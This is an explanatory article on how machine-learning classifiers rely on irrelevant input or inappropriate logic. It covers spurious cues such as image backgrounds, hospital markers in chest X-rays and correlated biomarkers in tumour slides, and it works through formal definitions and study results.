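# Irrelevant input and inappropriate logic in machine-learning classifiers

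## What does it mean for a classifier to use the wrong input or the wrong logic?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one category, or label, from a fixed list. A spam filter has two labels, while an image classifier may have a thousand. Engineers usually collect examples that people have already labelled and use an optimisation procedure to find a rule that reproduces those labels, rather than writing the rule themselves. The rule can be right most of the time for reasons that have little to do with the question its designers wanted it to answer, and they may not notice until circumstances change.

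A feature is any property of the input that a rule can use, such as the colour of a pixel, the presence of the word "not", or the outline of an animal. In older systems, engineers chose the features and wrote code to compute them. In deep learning, which trains networks made of many layers of simple numerical units, the network extracts its own features from raw pixels or words. The older practice forced developers to state their assumptions about which parts of the data were relevant, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, but deep learning removed that step.

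Training adjusts the network until its average loss over all the training examples is small, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The loss on an example is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. It depends only on the output and the label, so two networks that give the same outputs for different reasons have the same loss.

A large network can memorise its training examples, so developers set some of the data aside before training and measure accuracy on this held-out test set. A rule that rests on memorised examples will do badly on the test. But developers usually split the data at random, so the two parts resemble each other statistically, and a regularity that runs through the whole collection is present in the test set too. A network's reliance on such a regularity shows up only under distribution shift, which is a difference between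 the training data and the data the model receives in use.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such errors, is named after a horse. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited Clever Hans around Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tell the time and understand German, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions of the performance one at a time. He brought in other questioners, fitted the horse with blinders, and had people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves. He reported in 1907 that Hans succeeded only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could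 not. The questioner's posture and face tensed as the taps neared the correct number and relaxed when the horse reached it. Hans had learned to stop at this signal, which von Osten did not know he was giving.

### Wrong evidence and wrong rules

Like Hans, a classifier can give correct answers based on the wrong evidence. In a case that researchers often cite, snow in the picture changes a classifier's answer from "husky" to "wolf". The animal's appearance is the intended signal, the property that the designers want the classifier to use. Snow is a spurious cue, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change.

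A classifier can also use relevant evidence but apply a rule that does not fit the task. For example, the task might be to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The doctor paid the actor" does not, although it contains the same words. A classifier that only counts the words two sentences share is using relevant input, but it measures how similar their vocabulary is rather than whether one follows from the other.

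Inappropriate logic has no settled name in the literature, and many papers group it with irrelevant input under "spurious correlation" or "shortcut". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction. It separates the opportunities for shortcuts that a dataset offers, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass, from the way a network combines features into a decision. Its example of faulty combination is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". Skin texture is a real attribute of elephants and a sensible thing to use, but the networks wrongly treat it as enough to identify the animal and ignore the shape.

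For text, Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Take a text in which one feature $X_i$ has the value $x_i$, the remaining features have the values $x_{-i}$, and the correct label is $y$. Write $Y(X_i = x)$ for the label the text would have if someone set that one feature to $x$. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label changes when the feature changes:

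$$\text{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y = y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency starts from a text that lacks the feature and has some other label, and it is the chance that putting the feature in produces $y$:

$$\text{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y \neq y\big)$$

Averaged over many texts, the name of a film's director has low necessity and low sufficiency for the sentiment of a review. For example, replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves a favourable review favourable. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency for determining whether a sentence such as "The differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier statement. Nobody can tell without knowing that the "not" is there, but the word alone does not establish a contradiction.

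A good classifier should give the same output whatever the director's name, but it must use "not" and combine it correctly with the other words. The two cases therefore need different tests. A tester can replace the name and require the output to stay the same, but doing the same with "not" would penalise a good classifier, because the right answer changes. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - \text{PS}$. They concede that this may be too strict for language, where context can alter the effect of almost any word, so every feature would count as spurious to some degree.

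It is not always clear whether a classifier has used the wrong input or the wrong logic. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. This can be called wrong input if "input" means properties of the objects, since the network used location instead of shape. If "input" means regions of the image, one can equally say that the network responded to the relevant object but applied the wrong rule to it.

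### An example with cows and camels

The standard example of a spurious cue involves cows, which people tend to photograph in pastures, and camels, which they tend to photograph in deserts. Suppose a collection holds 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels, and 95% of the pictures of each animal show it on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. Compare the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" with a rule that uses the animal's shape, ignores the background, and is right nine times out of ten in any setting.

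All the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious cue form a group, so this collection has four.

| Group | Pictures | Grass rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **95%** | **90%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **0%** | **90%** |

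Let $p_g$ be the share of the pictures that belong to group $g$, and $\text{Acc}_g$ the accuracy within that group. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g \,\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g .$$

Average accuracy depends on the mix of animals and backgrounds in the test set. The grass rule's accuracy equals the share of animals on their usual background, which is 95% here and on any test set with the same composition. It drops to 50%, no better than chance, when backgrounds are evenly mixed, with 250 pictures in each group, and to 0% when the test set contains only cows on sand. The shape rule scores 90% in every one of these tests. A developer who compared the two rules on an ordinary held-out set would choose the grass rule, even though the shape rule is more accurate whenever fewer than 90% of the animals are on their usual background.

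Ye and colleagues write the same contrast in terms of loss. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, and a loss function $\ell$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,a)\mid g}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,a)\mid g}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over groups or over the examples in one group. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the grass rule has an average loss of 0.05 and a worst-group loss of 1, while the shape rule has 0.10 for both. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. The attribute $a$ helps define the groups but does not appear inside the loss, so nothing in this training favours a rule that ignores $a$.

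Worst-group accuracy has practical limits. With only 25 pictures of cows on sand, a single picture changes that group's accuracy by four percentage points. Someone must also have thought to record the background of each picture. If the cow pictures also carried a photographer's signature, accuracy grouped by background would not reveal a rule based on the signature. Low accuracy for one group also need not mean that the classifier relies on the background, since animals in unusual places may just be harder to see.

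### Formal definitions

Researchers agree on examples like this one far more readily than on a definition. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the field "terminologically fractured", and Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, observes that papers often invoke spurious correlations without defining them formally. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal and arises from chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 4% used causal reasoning to explain what made a correlation spurious. The most common criterion, used in 44%, was that the correlation does not generalise to unseen data. Others were relevance to the task (36%), harm (28%) and what a person would use (18%), with some papers counted more than once.

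Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and succeeds on a held-out test set from the same source, but fails when the test data differ systematically from the training data, while the intended solution still works. The grass rule is a shortcut, since it scores 95% on the ordinary test and 50% on the mixed one. The definition covers inappropriate logic as well as wrong evidence, because it concerns only where a rule succeeds and where it fails. Its weakness is that it depends on which shifted test data are chosen. Bell and Wang note that no rule can generalise to every possible distribution, and that requiring one to do so would make all correlations spurious. Even a rule based on the animal's shape would fail on photographs taken from directly overhead. Someone therefore has to decide which shifts are fair, based on what the designers want the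 classifier to do.

The survey by Ye and colleagues defines spurious correlation in terms of the data. An attribute is spurious if it does not predict the label, and its association with a label is a spurious correlation if the attribute occurs with more than one label. Grass qualifies because 475 cows and 25 camels stand on it. Since grass predicts "cow" quite well in this collection, "does not predict" has to mean that grass does not make an animal a cow. The definition needs that phrase because an attribute can occur with several labels without being spurious. For example, if an annotator mislabelled one cow as a camel, the shape of a cow would also occur with both labels.

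The definition no longer applies if all 500 cows stand on grass and all 500 camels on sand, because each background then occurs with a single label. Yet this is the worst case for the designers, since no picture contradicts the grass rule. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* and argue that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. This definition covers the perfect correlation, but it requires a person to say which features are relevant, and the answer changes with the purpose. If the designers wanted to sort animals by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature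 and the animal's shape the spurious one.

Probability theory offers a way to say more precisely when a cue adds something in training that it will not add later. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, study how to predict which of several optimisation algorithms will do best on a given mathematical problem, but their definition carries over to pictures. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part and require two conditions:

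$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in deployment}.$$

The sign $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "once we know". So during training the spurious part carries information about the label $y$ that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries no such information.

Now suppose that the core part is the animal's shape, the other part is the background, and the shape determines the label. In the training pictures, an animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.95 and an animal on sand is a cow with probability 0.05, so the background alone is highly informative. But if the animal is known to have the shape of a cow, the probability is 1 on either background. The background then adds no information, so the condition on training fails and the background is not a spurious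 feature under this definition. A trained network may still use it. Steinmann and colleagues note that spurious correlations usually exist alongside relevant ones, and that models could in principle rely on the relevant ones alone but frequently do not.

The conclusion changes if the core part is the shape that a network recovers from the pixels. Suppose the network recovers the shape correctly in 90% of the pictures, whatever the background. In the training data, an animal whose recovered shape is a cow's is actually a cow with probability 0.994 on grass but only 0.32 on sand. With evenly mixed backgrounds, both probabilities are 0.9. The background now meets both conditions. The definition therefore suits problems in which the core features leave considerable uncertainty, such as those in the experiment by Tanaka and colleagues. They rescaled their problems, which altered many of the features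 but not the behaviour of the algorithms. A model using all the features explained 85% of the variance in performance on the original problems and 23% on the rescaled ones. A model using only the unaffected features explained 45% on both.

The gap between what is informative in the data and what a network actually uses suggests defining a shortcut relative to a particular model. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, do this by comparing pairs of inputs. For two features $\alpha$ and $\beta$, let $\Omega_\alpha$ be the pairs that differ in $\alpha$ and agree in $\beta$, and $\Omega_\beta$ the pairs that differ in $\beta$ and agree in $\alpha$. For a classifier $f$ and true labels $Y$ they compute

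$$S_k(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta_{f(X_i), f(X_j)} - \delta_{Y(X_i), Y(X_j)} \;\big|\; (X_i, X_j) \sim \Omega_k\,\big],$$

where $k$ is $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and $\delta$ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha$ is smaller than $S_\beta$, and half the difference between them measures the bias.

Let $\alpha$ denote the background and $\beta$ the shape. The grass rule gives two cows on different backgrounds different labels, although their true labels agree, so $S_\alpha = 0 - 1 = -1$. It gives a cow and a camel on the same background the same label, although their true labels differ, so $S_\beta = 1 - 0 = 1$. The shape determines the true label here, so the background would not count as spurious under the definition by Tanaka and colleagues, yet the bias is 1, the largest possible value. A classifier that makes no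 mistakes has a bias of 0.

Inaccuracy alone also affects the measure. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature fully determines the label, any classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut feature relative to that feature. If the shape rule from the table makes errors at random on one picture in ten, its measured bias towards the background is 0.18, even though it never uses the background. A small positive value may therefore reflect ordinary mistakes, and only a comparison with an equally accurate classifier known to ignore the background could distinguish them from actual use of the background.

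## Which irrelevant parts of a picture do image classifiers use?

The object in a photograph usually fills only part of the frame, so a classifier also receives the grass, sky or furniture around it, which can affect the labels it gives. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The service gave the label "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for cows in a pasture, but its five most confident labels for cows on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

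### Animals in unfamiliar places

A few pictures cannot show how common such failures are. Ordinary photo collections are also a poor way to measure them, because photographers choose the scene and the light as well as the animal. Beery and colleagues instead used pictures from camera traps. Biologists fix these cameras in one place, and heat or motion triggers them, so no photographer selects the scene and the background hardly changes between pictures.

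The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. Some pictures showed no animal, and the rest showed one of 15 kinds, such as coyotes or bobcats. At ten of the locations, they trained the network on pictures from even-numbered days and tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days. They used nine other locations only for testing, and the last one to decide when to stop training. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for training and comparing image classifiers.

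| Input to the network | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole picture, best of a sequence | 14.9% | 28.7% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped picture, best of a sequence | 5.5% | 12.1% |

These figures leave out the empty pictures. The cameras took up to five pictures each time something triggered them, and the "best of a sequence" rows count a sequence as correct if the network got any of its pictures right. Even on this generous count, errors roughly doubled at the new locations.

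The new locations were in the same region and had the same species, and the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. But each location had its own mix. A network could therefore guess the animal by recognising the place, and that guess would be wrong elsewhere.

The experiment shows that the network's accuracy depended on where a picture was taken, but it does not isolate the background as the cause. If the background were the whole explanation, cropping each picture to a box around the animal should have closed most of the gap between familiar and new locations. Cropping reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new locations. Some of the improvement has nothing to do with removing the background, because cropping also enlarges the animal, which helps at every location. The cropped pictures also still contain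 a little background, as well as the local lighting and the camera's angle of view.

More training pictures from the same places made little difference to accuracy at new locations. On cropped pictures from those locations, accuracy was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten did not noticeably help either, although Beery and colleagues expected many more than ten would. They estimated that the network needed 10,000 examples of a species to match, at new locations, its error rate with 500 examples at familiar ones.

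A second kind of network, which had to draw a box around each animal, was less affected by the change of location. Its score on a standard measure of detection fell from about 77% to 71%. The drop may have been smaller because the location is a good clue to which species will walk past but a poor clue to where in the frame the animal will be.

These results are for networks from 2018, but researchers still use the pictures to test newer networks. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines them with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti in East Africa to test whether a classifier still works when the continent changes.

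### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting pictures apart and recombining them. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures from ImageNet for each of nine broad categories: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They used software to separate each object from its background, so they could paste it onto the background of another picture or remove it.

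The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, in each condition. The researchers trained one copy on ImageNet-9 and another on a set with about four times as many pictures from the same categories. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 73.8% | 89.9% |
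| Object on a background from a random category | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong category | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Background only, object's box filled with more background | 40.5% | 43.6% |
| Background only, object's box filled with black | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Background with the object's outline filled with black | 42.2% | 55.8% |

The pasted pictures have rough edges and small traces of the old background, which could confuse a network whatever the new background is. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared objects on random backgrounds with objects on backgrounds from their own category, rather than with the original pictures, so that both sets were edited the same way. Accuracy is lower on random backgrounds by 20 percentage points for the first network and 14 for the second. It also falls by 12 and 6 points, respectively, between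 the original pictures and those with a background from the right category, and the editing may cause much of that drop.

Backgrounds alone also contain a lot of information about the category. A network trained only on backgrounds correctly classified 50% of new backgrounds and 49% of the original pictures. Some of this success may come from the size of the missing object, since the filled-in box where it had been can be visible. To check, the researchers gave the background-only pictures to a network trained on objects against black, which had learned nothing about backgrounds. It scored about 23%, roughly twice the rate of guessing. The size of the box therefore explains some of the result, but not all of it.

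Some backgrounds mislead a network much more than the average one does. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network name the background's category instead of the object's. When they placed the most misleading insect background behind objects that were not insects, the network answered "insect" 52% of the time. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and few users would meet such combinations by accident. In the unedited test pictures, the background misled the network about an object it could otherwise identify in only about 3% of cases.

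The opposite effect was much more common. For about 35% of the test pictures, the network trained on ImageNet-9 classified the original correctly but failed when the object was placed on a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needed the original background in these cases. The 35% figure is probably an overestimate, because the random-background pictures also contain marks left by editing.

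Training a network on objects placed against random backgrounds removed nearly all of its dependence on the background. This network scored between 71% and 75% on every test set that contained the object, whatever the background. But it scored 73% on the original pictures, compared with 86% for the network trained on them. The background does help in ordinary photographs, and Xiao and colleagues point out that people use it too, especially when an object is blurred or distorted.

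They also compared networks trained on all of ImageNet. When the background changed from the right category to a random one, the accuracy of the weakest network (67.9% on ImageNet) fell by 13.6 percentage points, and that of the strongest (80.0%) fell by 7.8. The better networks were also slightly better at classifying backgrounds alone, so they were still extracting information from backgrounds but had become better at recognising the object when the two conflicted.

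Xiao and colleagues could not explain why networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds than those trained on the nine categories. ImageNet has finer categories, such as individual breeds of dog, which backgrounds do little to distinguish, but training networks on finer categories reduced the loss by only 2.3 points. Varying the number of training pictures from a quarter of ImageNet-9 to four times its size made no noticeable difference.

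A background meant to be neutral, such as black, may itself affect a network's response. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore places its cut-out objects on black, on white, and on random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, as in natural scenes.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

People can reasonably disagree about whether the background of a photograph should count, but few would accept the hospital's name as evidence of pneumonia in a chest X-ray. Medical images are also convenient for testing, because researchers can train a network on one hospital's patients and try it on another's.

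Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

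| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other, though their results at Indiana were not significantly lower than at the hospital where they had trained. In the last row, the network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.733 at one and 0.805 at the other, yet 0.931 when the researchers pooled the same test X-rays.

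The explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%). In the pooled test, many of the pairs that the AUC compares consist of a patient with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and a patient without it from NIH. A network can get these pairs right by recognising the hospital. Suppose it does nothing else, and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray one score and every NIH X-ray a lower one. Let $t$ be the share of the pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and $f$ the share of the other X-rays that do. Counting ties as half,

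$$\text{AUC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + t - f).$$

In the whole collection, $t$ is 0.915 and $f$ is 0.201, which gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 on the test X-rays from a ranking of this kind, which ignored the images. That is higher than the network's 0.805 for telling sick from healthy patients within Mount Sinai.

The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Its appearance differs between hospitals. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity, however. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of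 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process and compress the images leave traces throughout.

The ability to recognise the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia network used that ability. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

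| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital carried no information about the disease, the network did equally well on the pooled test and at Indiana. As the hospital became more informative, the network did better on the pooled test but no better, and possibly worse, at Indiana. By the formula above, recognising the hospital gives an AUC of 0.5 in the balanced set and about 0.76 in the two most unbalanced ones. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between hospitals because the researchers changed the association between hospital and disease while keeping the sources of the X-rays the same.

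The Indiana figures are less certain than the rest because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. In the balanced set, the 95% confidence interval at Indiana runs from 0.645 to 0.819. Differences in labelling may also explain part of the loss between hospitals. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana, 0.815, so pooling the data did not make it worse at a new hospital. But its test result of 0.931 overstated how well it would perform at one.

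Zech and colleagues set the network's threshold to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test. The network then raised a false alarm for 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled X-rays, but for 77% of those at Indiana.

A hospital cannot avoid the problem simply by training a network on its own patients. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no mistakes in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

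### COVID-19

If every X-ray with a disease comes from one source and every X-ray without it from another, then $t = 1$ and $f = 0$ in the formula, and a classifier that recognises the source gets a perfect AUC of 1. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some datasets came close to this because developers needed images quickly and combined whatever collections they could find. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. They examined recent networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays, and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed at new hospitals.

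Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a richer set of data than earlier studies and still got high accuracy only on sources the network had seen in training. They suggest that networks can pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients stand or lie in them. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also names text printed on the image as something networks can pick up, and warns that collecting more data does not necessarily help.

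How a dataset was assembled seems to matter more than its size. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether sharpness and contrast could separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others in four collections. They could in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had compiled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had compiled. Those three may still contain other irrelevant cues, because the researchers looked only for these two.

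One possible remedy is to remove everything outside the lungs. Bassi and Attux tried this in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, using one network to cut out the lungs and another to classify them. They reported that the second network's attribution maps, which score how much each part of the image contributed to the output, highlighted areas that radiologists consider important. However, they still found a bias that came from the databases. This fits the finding by Zech and colleagues that most regions of an X-ray, not only its corners, can be used to identify the hospital.

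### Marks that doctors leave behind

Testing a classifier at a new hospital exposes cues specific to one hospital, but it can miss cues that all hospitals share. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by putting a tube into the chest to drain the air around the lung, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has a drain. The drain is easy to see, while the collapsed lung can be subtle. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain, and may then miss emergency department patients who don't have a drain yet.

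Such a network could do well on stored X-rays from every hospital that tested it, because drains accompany collapsed lungs everywhere. But it would fail untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. To reveal the error, testers have to check the X-rays without drains separately. DeGrave and colleagues likewise conclude that tests on outside data are not enough to show that a network relies on medically relevant signs, since some shortcuts may also work at a new hospital.

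A portable X-ray machine can become a cue in a similar way, because staff use it for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. A dermatologist may lay a ruler beside a suspicious mole, or circle it in ink before removing it. If rulers and ink marks appear more often with malignant moles than with harmless ones in the training images, a classifier can lower its loss by treating them as signs of cancer. Its answer then partly repeats a doctor's earlier judgement. The classifier may raise a false alarm over a harmless mole with an ink mark, and may falsely reassure a person who photographs a melanoma at home without a ruler.

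### Tumour slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and increasingly scan as digital images. These images contain technical cues much like those in X-rays. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a plan for a study of prostate biopsies, explains that clinics select patients differently, so the share of aggressive cancers differs between them. If each clinic also uses its own scanner, a network can learn to associate the look of a scanner's images with a more or less serious diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists staining, image compression and slice thickness among the things that differ between laboratories, and mentions a project that had to treat even the individual glass slide as a source of bias.

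A harder problem is that a network can use one property of a tumour as a proxy for another, even when all the slides look technically alike. Many developers now train networks to predict biomarkers from slides. A biomarker is a measurable property, such as a mutation in a certain gene, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Laboratory tests measure biomarkers directly, but predicting them from an existing slide would be cheaper and faster.

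Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such networks in a 2026 study in Nature Biomedical Engineering, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial (womb lining) cancer. Their replies to the referees, in the journal's *Peer Review File*, describe the method. They first looked for biomarkers that occur together more or less often than expected by chance. They then trained networks to predict one biomarker and measured the AUC separately among patients with the same status for the other. If a network recognises the first biomarker itself, its AUC should not drop much within these subgroups.

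The clearest case involves colorectal cancer and two biomarkers, a mutation in a gene called BRAF and microsatellite instability (MSI). Microsatellites are short, repetitive stretches of DNA. In some tumours the cell's system for repairing copying errors has broken down, so the length of these stretches varies, and doctors call such tumours MSI-high. A network can come to confuse the two biomarkers as follows:

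1. MSI-high colorectal tumours often have the BRAF mutation, while other colorectal tumours seldom do.
2. MSI can change how the tissue looks. In endometrial cancer, for example, it often goes with large numbers of immune cells, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology for Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer*.
3. Developers train a network to predict the BRAF mutation. The network can reduce its loss by giving a high score to any tumour that looks MSI-high, even if it cannot see any effect of the mutation itself.
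4. On a test set with the usual mix of tumours, the score is fairly accurate, because the two biomarkers still occur together.
5. Among MSI-high tumours alone, nearly all have the same look, so it no longer separates those with the mutation from those without it.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 tumours are MSI-high, and that 60 of these and 40 of the other 850 have the BRAF mutation. A network that recognises MSI perfectly but cannot recognise BRAF at all gives high scores to 60 of the 100 tumours with the mutation and 90 of the 900 without it. The formula from the pneumonia example, with $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, gives an AUC of 0.75. The AUC is only 0.5 when calculated separately for the MSI-high tumours or for the rest.

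In the actual study, the AUC for BRAF fell substantially when the researchers separated the patients by MSI, and the AUC for MSI fell when they separated them by BRAF. A wrong prediction could lead doctors to choose the wrong drug, because they can treat MSI-high tumours with drugs that lift restraints on the immune system, such as pembrolizumab, but treat tumours that have the common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the growth signals it produces.

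The same thing happened with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting mutations in a gene called TP53 was 0.84 across all patients but about 0.73 when Dawood and colleagues trained and tested within a single grade. One referee suggested that differences between groups of patients might have caused this, so Dawood and colleagues repeated the grade analysis with only the 717 White patients. The AUC for predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors was 0.85 across this group but 0.66 among the group's lowest-grade tumours.

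For endometrial cancer, they also compared patients from the training collection with patients from a second collection, where TP53 mutations had a different association with grade. The figures are again AUCs for predicting TP53 mutations.

| Network and patients | All grades | High grade only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker, original collection | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Predicts one biomarker, second collection | 0.61 | 0.53 |
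| Predicts several biomarkers, original collection | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Predicts several biomarkers, second collection | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another of their networks had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the original collection but only 0.36 on those in the second. An AUC below 0.5 means that the network tended to rank tumours without the mutation above those with it. The researchers attribute this to the mutation's different association with grade in the two collections. All the tumours in this comparison were high-grade, so grade itself cannot have produced the ranking. The network must have responded to finer differences in appearance, which may accompany grade.

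One referee asked whether the problem was specific to the networks the team had chosen. The team built the networks in the table on TITAN, a much larger model already trained on 330,000 slides and their written reports, and these networks had the same weakness as the smaller ones. Training a network to predict several biomarkers at once did not remove it either.

A network's AUC can be lower within a grade even if the network has used nothing irrelevant. If a mutation makes a tumour grow more aggressively, an aggressive appearance is legitimate, though weak, evidence of the mutation. Tumours of the same grade also look more alike, so even a good network would distinguish them less accurately. The subgroup results show that much of the accuracy came from differences between grades. Whether that is a fault depends on what the prediction adds to the information the doctor already has.

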